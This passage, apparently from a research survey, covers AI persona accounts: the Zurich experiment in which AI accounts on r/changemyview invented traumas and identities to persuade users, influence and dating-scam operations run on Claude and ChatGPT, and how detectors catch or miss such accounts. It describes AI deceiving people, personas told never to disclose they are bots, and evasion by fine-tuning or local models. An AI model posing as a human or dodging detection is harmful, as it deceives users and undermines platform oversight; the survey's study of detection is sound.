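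There is no false-alarm rate either, so it isn't clear how many new human users the same filters shadow-banned. The 13 accounts that got through the first two weeks stayed up until the moderators made the experiment public. Alpert and Adams ask why Reddit waited so long to ban them if it could detect such accounts, and the reason is probably that it had missed these 13.

### How persuasive the comments were

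The researchers discarded posts whose authors or moderators later deleted them, which left 478 of the 1,061. The AI comments on these posts earned deltas far more often than human comments did:

| Comments | What the writer worked from | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | The post and guesses about the poster | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
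| AI, community-aligned | The post, after training on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | – | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personalisation, which relied on the profiling that later caused so much anger, had little or no effect. The personalised and generic comments differed by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the conditions were about equal in size. The model trained to write like a successful member of the forum did worst of the three, but still better than the human average.

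The researchers say the AI persuaded people at three to six times the human rate. There are several reasons to doubt that figure. The first is that 55% of the posts were deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, less than half the rate of the best condition. This check is rough because the total may include comments hidden by a shadow ban. Still, 7.7% is nearly three times the human rate, so deleted posts probably don't explain the whole advantage.

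The human baseline is also easy to beat, because it includes every direct reply to a post, however hasty, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. A person who wrote 16 replies and posted only the best one would presumably earn more deltas too. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised comments did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of those who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The AI still had the advantage of 16 drafts, even over the most successful users. But anyone running AI persona accounts can generate 16 drafts for very little money, so the comparison is fairer as an estimate of what such an operator could achieve than as a measure of how well AI argues compared with people.

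The AI also avoided posts that depended on recent knowledge. According to MacGregor, the experiment coincided with the American election, and many posts at the time were about candidates and current issues. People may hold views on these subjects more firmly than views on, say, teachers' pay. The researchers found similar results across topics, but they don't say that they limited the human baseline to posts that the AI would have answered.

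Replying early could also have helped, since the poster was more likely to still be reading. The researchers report that their results held up when they accounted for the time of each comment.

Willison's more basic objection is that the models could invent whatever experience suited the argument, while honest human commenters could draw only on their own lives. The experiment may therefore show that making up personal stories wins more arguments, whether a person or a machine does it. Testing this would require a group of AI comments without invented experiences, which the experiment lacked.

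A delta is also a weak measure of a changed mind. In the researchers' example, from a discussion about paying some teachers, such as physics teachers, more, the poster gives a delta and thanks the commenter for pointing out factors the poster had ignored. The poster conceded something but may still want to pay physics teachers more. Nobody asked posters for their opinions before and after, as controlled studies of persuasion do, or checked whether any change lasted. People who post on r/changemyview have also said they are willing to reconsider, which most social media users have not.

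Alpert and Adams add that some of the posters the AI accounts persuaded may have been bots too. The researchers did not control for this, though there is no evidence that it happened often enough to matter.

### The lives the accounts invented

Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the accounts' 1,532 released comments claimed an identity or personal experience, such as a nationality, a profession or having survived abuse. They also found that 46.1% referred to the identity of the person addressed. Two thirds of the comments did at least one of these.

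Some of the claims were extreme. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and described what had happened to him at 15. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes that account, another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. An account called amicaliantes claimed to have been a surrogate mother when arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. Other claims were more ordinary. In Willison's example, a self-described centrist argues about immigration by going through the legal status of his wife's invented relatives from El Salvador.

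The invented identities were probably not confined to the personalised condition, although The Decoder suggests they were. With three conditions of similar size, only about a third of the comments would have been personalised, which is less than the 42.9% figure. The released archive doesn't show each comment's condition, so Jaidka and Ahmed couldn't check this directly or test whether invented experiences earned more deltas.

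Their percentages are approximate because a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the comments. The researchers reviewed 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors. However, when given different instructions, the same model judged that 64.7% of the comments appealed to first-hand experience, which is hard to reconcile with 42.9% claiming any identity or experience. The true share depends on where one draws the line between an opinion and a claim about one's life.

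Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 93.3% of the AI comments disagreed with or corrected the poster and 74.8% cited outside sources such as laws or research. In earlier studies of human counter-arguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed call this difference a signature of the AI accounts, but the human comments came from different discussions and were classified by different coders, and they say a comparison within the same discussions is still needed.

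Contradictions in an account's comments might have been a simpler clue for readers who opened its profile. The accounts averaged 20 claims each about the writer's own life, and the 13 that lasted probably made more. The draft describes no step in which the software checked new claims against earlier ones. An account that claimed to be a surrogate mother one week could have claimed an incompatible past the next. No users reported such contradictions to the researchers.

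### The dispute over the ethics

The University of Zurich's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. The moderators add that the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

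The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment, as their study plan required. MacGregor says they answered questions openly and handed over their accounts and ethics documents. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologize and help stop publication. The ethics committee's chair replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but the committee had no power to prevent publication. The university considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April.

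The researchers argued that asking for consent would have defeated the purpose, because people who know about an experiment, and are often paid to take part, may not react as they would to a real manipulator. They also said that the posters had asked for counter-arguments, that a researcher had read every comment, and that 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible in a forum of that size. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI but said the importance of the subject justified it.

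The moderators answered that people came to the forum to talk to other people and had not agreed to be profiled or experimented on. They saw nothing new in the results, noting that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. They also feared that publishing the study would encourage other researchers to experiment on users without their consent. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator says the moderation team gladly helps researchers who ask first, and lists studies it has supported.

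OpenAI's method is only a partial substitute, because it recruited testers to rate arguments rather than testing whether an undisclosed AI could change people's minds. The Reddit researchers also had reason to worry that a warning would alter behaviour. But the Thanksgiving experiment showed that people can consent to the possibility of hidden AI and still have a natural discussion. The researchers could have tried something similar in a forum set up for the purpose, though the users would have been fewer and less typical.

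Research ethics allows studies without prior consent in some cases. *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), an interview in Horizons, sets out the usual conditions: the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, the knowledge gained justifies the study, and participants learn the truth as soon as possible and can withdraw their data. The interviewee would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher asks the head of a school. The interviewee thought the study probably could not be called low-risk because it used an invented trauma therapist.

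The condition about knowledge is also a problem for the researchers, because their argument depended on the value of a realistic measurement, and the weak human baseline and invented biographies make that measurement hard to interpret. The human review is less reassuring because it let through the rape survivor's story. It also let through a comment, which The Decoder found among the accounts' posts, arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. In the prompt for profiling users, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

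Neither side measured harm to the people involved. The university judged the risks minimal without asking them, and MacGregor told Ho that he felt violated. He describes the main reaction among users as collective outrage. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried more about whether the forum could still do its job if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research warns of another risk in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), because companies have used earlier scandals as a reason to shut out independent researchers. But a few readers of Retraction Watch thought the findings were worth the damage.

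Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands. Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". A data protection official told Swissinfo that the apparent profiling of users might have broken the law. According to 9to5Mac, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, responded by planning to have outside services verify that users are human.

By 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish, and the university said the decision was their own. They later apologised to the forum and promised to stop using the data. MacGregor thinks the researchers meant well, though he says most of his fellow moderators disagree. He welcomed the apology but still wanted to know whether the researchers would delete the data and whether anyone would tell the users who had replied to the accounts.

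## AI persona accounts uncovered in real operation

The Zurich researchers eventually told the moderators about their experiment. People who run AI persona accounts for money or politics don't disclose them, so outsiders usually learn of the accounts through an operator's mistake or from an AI company that notices what a customer is asking its model to write.

### The fox8 network

An early network was discovered because its accounts posted ChatGPT's refusals, which typically contained the phrase "as an AI language model". A program that posts whatever the model returns will also post its refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets posted by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023.

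Most of those accounts probably belonged to people. Yang and Menczer checked 100 by hand, and 76 appeared to belong to humans sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. The sites had the same IP address, took their articles from publications such as Vox and Forbes, and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 accounts that had linked to at least one of the sites and named the network after one of those sites, fox8.news.

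The real network may have been larger. As a comparison group, the researchers used the 7,972 accounts that had posted the phrase but weren't in the network, and 7,972 plus 1,140 is exactly 9,112. So every account they counted had made the mistake at least once, and any that never did would be missing from the total. There were probably other networks too. If 24% of the 9,112 accounts were bots, as in the sample, that makes about 2,200, nearly twice the size of fox8. (With only 100 accounts checked, the true number could be anywhere from 1,400 to 3,000.)

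The fox8 accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency. About a quarter of their tweets were original, and the rest were replies and reposts. Many accounts posted selfies stolen from real people. Most were over seven years old, so Surfshark's advice to check when an account was created would have been little help.

Their mistakes partly show what the operator had asked for. Of 1,205 tweets that revealed the use of AI, 81% were refusals to write something harmful. Harmless requests rarely produce refusals, so this figure doesn't show what share of all requests were for abuse. Another 12% came from requests the model couldn't carry out, such as looking up a tweet to reply to it, so the operator was evidently also using ChatGPT for conversation.

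Yang and Menczer write that even experts couldn't easily recognise an individual fox8 account, and the automated detectors they tried also did badly. The pattern across accounts was much clearer. Each account followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas in ordinary social networks a few accounts have a great many followers and most have few. Any two fox8 accounts were also about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from the comparison group.

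An LLM can easily write different posts for each of a thousand accounts. But the operator still wanted the accounts to boost one another and advertise the same websites, and better writing doesn't hide that pattern. It is a clue for researchers with access to Twitter's data, but someone who gets one reply from one account can't see it.

Yang and Menczer didn't measure how real users responded. The average account had 74 followers, about 14 of them from the network itself, and nobody knows how many of the other 60 were people.

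### Political campaigns

Since 2025, much of the evidence has come from AI companies, which can read the requests operators make. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran over 100 accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients in several countries. Claude wrote replies to suit each account's political persona and decided whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore each post.

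These accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thinks the operator cared more about steady contact than about going viral. Engagement is a weak measure because merely liking a stranger's post can count. Anthropic doesn't say how many people replied or whether any of them suspected the accounts weren't human.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides the best evidence on what determines a fake account's audience. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. One tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

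Since the same prompt produced all of the tweets, OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably explain the difference in views. A tweet's view count, whether 57 or 150,000, therefore doesn't show whether readers believed the account was genuine. These accounts also posted material that didn't come from OpenAI's models, so AI may not have written most of their posts.

As far as investigators could see, few other networks of fake accounts drew that much attention. The table lists five networks that the companies described in 2026. The same OpenAI publication covers the Argentine campaign, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers the Chinese one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the other three.

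| Operation | Fake accounts | What the AI did | Response from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency with audiences on six continents | Over 250 commenters, and about 70 posing as news outlets | Wrote or rewrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little sign of any |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 | Helped build the software behind the accounts, and rewrote news | Unknown |
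| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | No total given | Wrote articles and comments | Usually fewer than ten reactions to a Facebook post |
| Chinese campaign against American data centres | No total given | Wrote comments and made images | Little or none |
| Kenyan campaign praising a minister | No total given | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | None found |

The total of the second column is not a reliable count of AI persona accounts. In the French case, Claude wrote the articles and many of the commenting accounts had AI-generated photos, but Anthropic doesn't say who or what wrote their comments. In the Malaysian case, the clearest use of Claude was to build software for managing the accounts and choosing which voters to target.

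Coordination helped expose the French network, as it had with fox8. On 11 September 2025, its websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, although Claude had adjusted the tone for different regions. Most of the commenting accounts were also created in the same two months.

The Argentine campaign shows that such accounts can post often and still reach hardly anyone. Its instructions called for 20 posts a day from each account, but most of the comments went under articles that the operation had produced itself. The main exception was complaints under music posts by *Rolling Stone* Argentina, which had published a critical article about the alleged cult leader. Someone replied "eh????" to one of these complaints under an Instagram post about a musician. That person clearly found the comment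 odd, but perhaps only because it had nothing to do with the music.

### Evidence that someone was deceived

Low engagement doesn't rule out deception, and a few cases offer better evidence of it than view counts. In another operation OpenAI uncovered, probably run from Russia, a user generated articles that African news websites published under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin. He supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg.

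The editors presumably took Godsin for a real person, or at least didn't check. But they saw only a byline and a finished article, which is much less than people see of a social media account that has to reply to them.

An operation aimed at Iranians, which Anthropic linked to the exiled opposition group MEK, involved real conversations. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk politics with his contacts. Anthropic writes that, to its knowledge, the contacts didn't know. That is plausible, but Anthropic inferred it from seeing no sign of suspicion, not from asking anyone. The contacts already trusted the man the AI was impersonating.

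### Dating apps

Far more people talked with AI personas in a fraud run by a studio in China, which operated more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which had talked with at least 25,000 people. The personas ran on Claude and accounted for about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or up to 94 per person, nearly seven a day.

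The studio also recruited real people and mixed their profiles into the same feed, with about one human profile for every three AI ones. These workers did what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following users back on social media. Another AI model suggested three replies for their written messages, and they tapped one.

This arrangement defeats some obvious checks. A video call would prove only that one match was a real person, and a model might still have written the messages that led up to it. A suspicious user who insisted on a call and got one could nevertheless conclude that the app was genuine. Claude's personas had instructions to deflect requests for calls or photos and never to disclose that they were automated.

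Many of the 25,000 were very likely deceived. They had come to meet someone, the app had promised them humans, and messaging used up a quota that they had to pay to refill. Still, Anthropic does not report how many people paid or how many believed their matches were real. Some may have suspected that their matches were fake and carried on because they enjoyed the conversation.

The studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Dividing the number of these users by the total would give a real-life rate of unprompted suspicion, which no experiment has measured properly. Anthropic hasn't published the figure. The rate would still leave out users who had doubts but didn't voice them, and on these apps someone who suspected every match would have been right three times out of four.

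These apps also differ from ordinary social media because the studio that ran the fake accounts owned the apps, so no independent platform was looking for fake accounts. The studio still had to hide its methods from the app stores.

*Fauxmantic Overtures* (le Roux, 2026) describes AI-generated or AI-enhanced dating profiles on social media that lead people to a Chinese-operated scam. OpenAI found a network, very likely in Cambodia, that used social media ads to send Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot directed them to Telegram, where they received both automated replies and messages from human scammers using ChatGPT.

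OpenAI estimates that this network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. A payment is much stronger evidence of belief than a view or a like, since few people would send money if they knew the girlfriend and her "mentor" were fake. But the estimate relies on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT about their business, which OpenAI couldn't verify. Human scammers also did some of the talking, so nobody can say how many victims the AI alone would have fooled.

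### Commercial promotion

Companies that sell political influence often also do ordinary marketing. The person behind the Kenyan campaign in the table asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic started its investigation after a tip from OpenAI.

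Anthropic found that the political posts had reached no real people, but it gives no separate result for the advertising. That result would have been useful, because sales would be a fairly good test of whether such posts work. Accounts operate in much the same way whatever their purpose, so an operator who has learned to advertise products with them can quickly switch to promoting politicians.

Engagement can also be bought, so high numbers are as hard to interpret as low ones. The Malaysian platform had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Its own counters showed the millions of views and likes that the fake accounts had generated. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, has been buying fake engagement since 2019 to see whether platforms remove it. In its sixth annual test, services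 selling fake engagement were still widely available.

### Where an account is and who writes it

In November 2025, X began to show where accounts are based, which exposed accounts that had lied about their location. But a false location does not show that an AI writes the posts. People wrote the posts on the Internet Research Agency's accounts, and a person may likewise write every word on an account that claims to be in Texas but is run from Lagos. The Kenyan campaign appears to have been entirely domestic, so an accurate location would have made its accounts look more genuine.

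Location can still help investigators find a network. Facebook already shows where the managers of some pages are. One page in the Argentine campaign listed an editorial address in Argentina, but its managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. OpenAI could connect the campaign to AI because it had the generated text and could match it to what appeared online. Without such text, an outsider who sees the wrong country on a profile can tell that someone is lying, but not whether the posts are AI-generated.

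Operators can also disguise their location. The Malaysian platform regularly changed its accounts' IP addresses, from which a website can infer where a user is. An honest user who travels or connects through a VPN, which hides the user's real location, may also appear to be in the wrong place.

### Estimates of how many there are

The most careful estimates count AI-generated faces, because some image generators, such as StyleGAN, leave a simple trace by putting the eyes in almost exactly the same position in every picture. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) used this trace to search the profile pictures of 254,275 accounts that had tweeted on 1 June 2023, in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*.

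Software measured how far each pair of eyes was from the expected position and found 1,181 pictures that were close enough. Two of the researchers then checked each picture independently. Both were highly confident that 54 were AI-generated, and both thought that 113 were at least likely to be. These are 0.021% and 0.044% of the sample. The same percentages of the roughly 40 million accounts that tweeted on one day in September 2022 would be between 8,500 and 17,900 accounts.

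Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) used a different method in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* and found that 0.052% of nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures were AI-generated. The two results are close, especially since Ricker and colleagues excluded accounts with Twitter's default picture, which slightly raises their percentage.

The lower of the first two figures is based on only 54 accounts, so chance alone could move it by about a quarter in either direction. The accounts that the method misses cause a much larger error. It can miss faces from newer image generators, which don't fix the eyes in one place, and pictures that have been heavily stretched or tilted. Yang and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a minimum. The figures are also from 2023, and much better image generators have become common since then.

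These figures also don't measure AI persona accounts. A person may write everything that appears under an AI-generated face. Yang and colleagues also collected 1,420 accounts with such faces, and only 67 of them belonged to a group known to use ChatGPT. The figures also leave out accounts that an LLM runs under a stolen photograph. The estimate for social bots of every kind, 9 to 15%, is hundreds of times higher. The share of AI persona accounts could be well above the estimate for AI-generated faces and well below the one for all bots.

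Estimating the share of AI-generated accounts from their text is harder still. Yang and Menczer tried it in May 2023, using an OpenAI detector and a threshold that had separated the fox8 accounts from human ones fairly well. Of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts with usable tweets, 815 scored above the threshold, which would mean 41% were bots. But when the researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, they found only a few that looked suspicious and couldn't definitely attribute any of those to an LLM. Some people's scores had been raised by tweets as short as "amen".

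So nearly all of the 41% may have been false alarms. In principle, one can correct for these:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

A small error in a detector's assumed false-alarm rate can greatly change any estimate of how much social media text is AI-generated. Suppose a detector flags 10% of all posts and catches 80% of the AI-generated ones. If it also flags 5% of human posts, the true share of AI posts is 6.7%. If it flags 9% of human posts, the true share is only 1.4%, an almost fivefold difference. A detector tested on essays may well behave differently on tweets. Even a perfect estimate would include posts by real people who had a model tidy up their English.

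### The accounts that nobody caught

Everything known about these networks comes from accounts that somebody caught, and those accounts are unlikely to be typical. The fox8 operator could have avoided discovery by filtering out a single phrase. AI companies see only what passes through their own models, and an operator can avoid them by running a freely downloadable model on private computers. OpenAI describes a large Chinese operation that used local copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned of this only because someone involved also asked ChatGPT to polish the operation's status reports.

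This makes the low engagement hard to interpret. AI persona accounts may be bad at attracting an audience, or weak campaigns may be the ones that get caught, since a group of brand-new accounts that all post the same opinion in the same week is both unconvincing and easy to find. AI companies also stop some operations before the accounts have time to find an audience. Anthropic says it did so in several cases, and that it can't directly observe what happens to text after it leaves its platform.

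Selective publication has the opposite effect. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so the ones it left out may have achieved even less. Both companies also benefit from showing that they catch misuse early, although this doesn't make their individual findings wrong.

One could try to estimate the number of missed accounts by comparing two independent searches. If a platform has already removed 80% of the accounts that an outside investigator finds, it probably catches around 80% of accounts of that kind. The available comparisons differ widely. OpenAI checked a group of accounts linked to one Chinese campaign and found that X had apparently suspended all of them on its own. When Yang and colleagues checked in December 2023, Twitter had suspended all 1,066 accounts in their largest network but only 14.9% of their other accounts.

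These results imply that the platform missed either almost nothing or about six accounts for every one it caught. Both could be accurate for the networks studied. The method also fails for accounts that neither side knows how to look for, such as a single persona with an ordinary photograph, no partners and nothing to sell yet.

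## What classifiers and platforms catch

Classifiers trained on posts by a particular model recognise that model's text far better than people do. They do much worse with a model outside their training data, which is the usual situation on a real platform. Platforms also have other evidence, such as where an account signs up from and which accounts it follows, but their published removal figures don't show how many AI persona accounts they miss.

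### How automated detection works

Some detectors measure how predictable a post's wording is, because an LLM usually picks words it has calculated to be likely. The detector runs the post through a language model to find how probable each word was, given the words before it. Unusually predictable words give the post a high score, and the detector labels it AI if the score passes a threshold. This works best with the same model that wrote the post, which an outsider rarely has. Binoculars avoids the need for that model by comparing probabilities from two freely available ones.

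Other detectors learn from examples. Researchers label posts as human-written or AI-written, then train a small language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, to tell them apart. The trained classifier can pick up on differences nobody thought to look for, but it can also pick up on differences that exist only because of how the researchers collected the examples.

An account's behaviour may look automated even if its text doesn't. Wang and colleagues turn an account's history into a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply. They then compress the string with ordinary software for shrinking files. A repetitive string such as ORPORPORP shrinks more than the irregular string a person tends to produce, so the compressed size shows how regular the account is. (The string records the order of the actions but not their timing.)

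Simple rules about behaviour can fail badly. Wang and colleagues also tested BotRuler, an older detector based on signs such as how often an account posts and how fast it gains friends. It caught 99.9% of the bots in the fox8 data, but its other results imply that it also flagged about 91% of the humans.

Links between accounts also provide evidence, and they made the fox8 network much easier to recognise than any of its individual members. The software maps accounts as points and follows or replies as lines, then classifies each account partly by its neighbours. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, methods of this type correctly classified 52 to 98% of the fox8 accounts, depending on the method. These methods have little evidence to use when an account operates alone.

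A platform can first stop an account at sign-up, when it can see the device, network address and email or phone number behind each attempt and block those that closely resemble many others. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* mentions millions of blocked attempts a day on Facebook. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026), Reddit uses LLMs to look for suspicious activity from the moment someone creates an account.

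### Classifiers on single posts

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, November 2025) tested how well a classifier could separate real replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit from AI ones. Nine freely downloadable models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, wrote one-sentence replies imitating particular users, based on a description of each user. For each model, the researchers trained a BERT classifier on equal numbers of human and AI replies and tested it on new ones. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model.

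The researchers then tried to make the AI replies seem more human. Showing the model examples of a user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts by that user lowered it by another 2 to 10. Choosing among several drafts usually lowered it further. The description of the user had almost no effect and sometimes made the replies slightly easier to identify. Replies from the one large model, with 70 billion parameters, were no harder to detect than those from the small models.

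After the best combination of adjustments, the classifier was still right about 70 to 80% of the time. If it made both kinds of error equally often, its d′ was between 1.0 and 1.7, whereas people who compared AI and human Reddit threads in Bouleimen and colleagues' experiment had a d′ of about 0.4. Pagan and colleagues think people notice whether a text is plausible on the surface but miss differences in how it expresses emotion. Their classifiers relied heavily on a reply's toxicity, and words for positive emotion, affection and optimism also distinguished AI from human replies.

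Describing a character didn't help against classifiers, although a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the three-party Turing test, where the judges were people. A persona can make a model write the way people expect a person to write, but a classifier may still detect that its word choices differ from those of real users.

The AI replies may have been easier to identify because only they were limited to one sentence, and word count was one of the useful clues. The classifier was also trained on replies from the same model it was tested on, so 70 to 80% is what a platform might achieve if it knew which model an operator was using and how.

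In June 2025, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko published *When Detection Fails*, with a collection of 505,159 AI posts on 11 contested topics, such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, to compare with 11,000 human tweets. Some posts came from ordinary versions of GPT-4o and three smaller models, and others came from versions that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on up to 2,000 real tweets about other subjects. The fine-tuning cost at most $26 per model.

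The table shows how often different judges were right about posts from GPT-4o. Guessing would give 50% for the three detectors.

| Judge | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on posts by the same version | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Classifier trained only on ordinary GPT-4o | Same as above | 50.5% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |

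The 250 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, judged posts from either an ordinary or a fine-tuned model. Assuming they favoured neither answer, their d′ was about 0.6 for the ordinary model and 0.2 for the fine-tuned one. The best classifier had a d′ of about 1.1 on the fine-tuned model's posts, so these posts did differ from human ones. But a classifier could find the differences only after training on posts from a similarly fine-tuned model, and an operator has no reason to publish such a model.

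Pagan and colleagues found that fine-tuning had mixed effects and sometimes made replies easier to identify, whereas Dawkins and colleagues found that it had the largest effect of anything they tried. The results are compatible. Companies train most chat models to be helpful assistants, which gives them a recognisable style. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned only these assistants, while Pagan and colleagues also tested models without assistant training. Fine-tuning mainly helped disguise the assistants and often backfired with the other models, which had less of that style to lose. Pagan and colleagues also applied fine-tuning last, after other adjustments had already removed some of the differences from human writing.

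### Classifiers on whole accounts

A platform usually needs to know whether an account is AI, not whether a single post is. TRACE-Bot, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, combines the account's profile, its string of actions and the scores that two text detectors give its tweets. They tested it on the fox8 accounts and on BotSim-24, a dataset of real users and simulated bots. It was right about 98.46% of the accounts in the first and 97.50% in the second. Their other results imply the following numbers:

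| Test data | Bots caught | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| fox8 | 225 of 228 | 4 of 228 |
| BotSim-24 | 199 of 200 | 9 of 200 |

These results look less impressive when profiles and tweets are tested separately. With the profile alone, TRACE-Bot did just as well on fox8 (98.46%) and better on BotSim-24 (99.00%). With the tweets alone, it was right only 82% and 80% of the time. The bot and human profiles in these datasets may therefore differ in ways that have little to do with AI. The fox8 bots were active in 2023, but the human accounts used for comparison came from collections made for other studies between about 2017 and 2019. Any change in Twitter's profile data between those dates could help separate the groups. In BotSim-24, the simulation that produced the bots may have left its own traces in their profiles.

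In June 2026, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues published a text-only detector in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They trained it on Reddit and Telegram discussions in 17 languages, in which two models, Gemma 3n and the much larger Qwen3, had imitated real users. They report its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

On new posts from the same collection, the best version had an AUC of 0.969. On single fox8 tweets, which came from another platform and another model, no version exceeded 0.722. Other researchers' detectors did worse on those tweets. One had an AUC of 0.999 on its own kind of data but 0.620 on the fox8 tweets.

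Averaging the scores of all an account's tweets raised the AUC on fox8 to 0.989, and 20 tweets were enough for about 0.97. By the standard conversion, one tweet gives a d′ of about 0.8 and 20 tweets give about 2.7, compared with 3.7 if every tweet had added independent evidence. Access to an account's history therefore improves detection a lot, but the similarity between tweets limits the improvement.

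Trokhymovych and colleagues expect their detector to struggle with bots more advanced than the carelessly run fox8 accounts of 2023. Both account-level studies used the fox8 accounts because they are among the very few AI accounts from real operations that researchers can download.

### Why accuracy falls on live platforms

Short posts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. The best version of Trokhymovych and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.920 on posts of up to 50 characters and 0.990 on posts of more than 150. The same version did much better in English (AUC 0.978) than in Chinese (0.733).

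Detectors have a larger problem with models they weren't trained on, even when those models are similar to ones they were trained on. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on tweets from the same set, using more of them for one copy than for the other. A classifier trained on posts by the first copy was right 86.4% of the time about new posts by that copy, while one trained on posts by the second was right about them 78.2% of the time. A platform faces many operators, each of whom may use a different model and change it at any time.

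It is less clear whether larger models are harder to detect. Trokhymovych and colleagues found Qwen3 harder to detect than the smaller Gemma 3n, but the two come from different companies, so something other than size may explain the difference. Dawkins and colleagues found that larger models were generally harder to detect after fine-tuning and when they reworked human tweets. When models without fine-tuning wrote from a topic description, the trained classifier was at least 99% accurate for models of every size. None of the four studies tested any of the leading models of 2026, so the accuracy of their detectors on posts by those models is unknown.

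Many real people also edit their posts with AI. Dawkins and colleagues had GPT-4o reword human tweets and labeled the results as AI, and a trained classifier distinguished them from the originals with 90% accuracy. On a real platform, even a perfect text detector would therefore flag people who had only used AI to reword their own opinions, along with AI persona accounts. Dawkins and colleagues add that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of people more often than others.

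Outside the laboratory, it is hard to know reliably which posts are AI-generated. Researchers use old posts to be sure that their human examples were written by people. Dawkins and colleagues took tweets from before March 2022, and Trokhymovych and colleagues' Reddit posts end in October 2018. Slang and topics have changed since then, so a classifier may partly learn to tell old posts from new ones. The Telegram messages in the 2026 study are more recent, but some of the supposedly human ones may be from bots.

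The fox8 data have a similar problem because the labels apply to accounts, not to single tweets. The bots also reposted other accounts' tweets, some of which people may have written. Such mislabelled examples may partly explain the low scores on single tweets.

### When most accounts are human

Even an accurate detector can flag more humans than AI accounts, because AI accounts may be rare. Suppose 1% of a platform's one million accounts are AI. A detector that catches 90% of them flags 9,000 AI accounts. If it also wrongly flags 5% of human accounts, it flags 49,500 humans. Only about 15% of its 58,500 flags are correct.

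In general, where b is the base rate:

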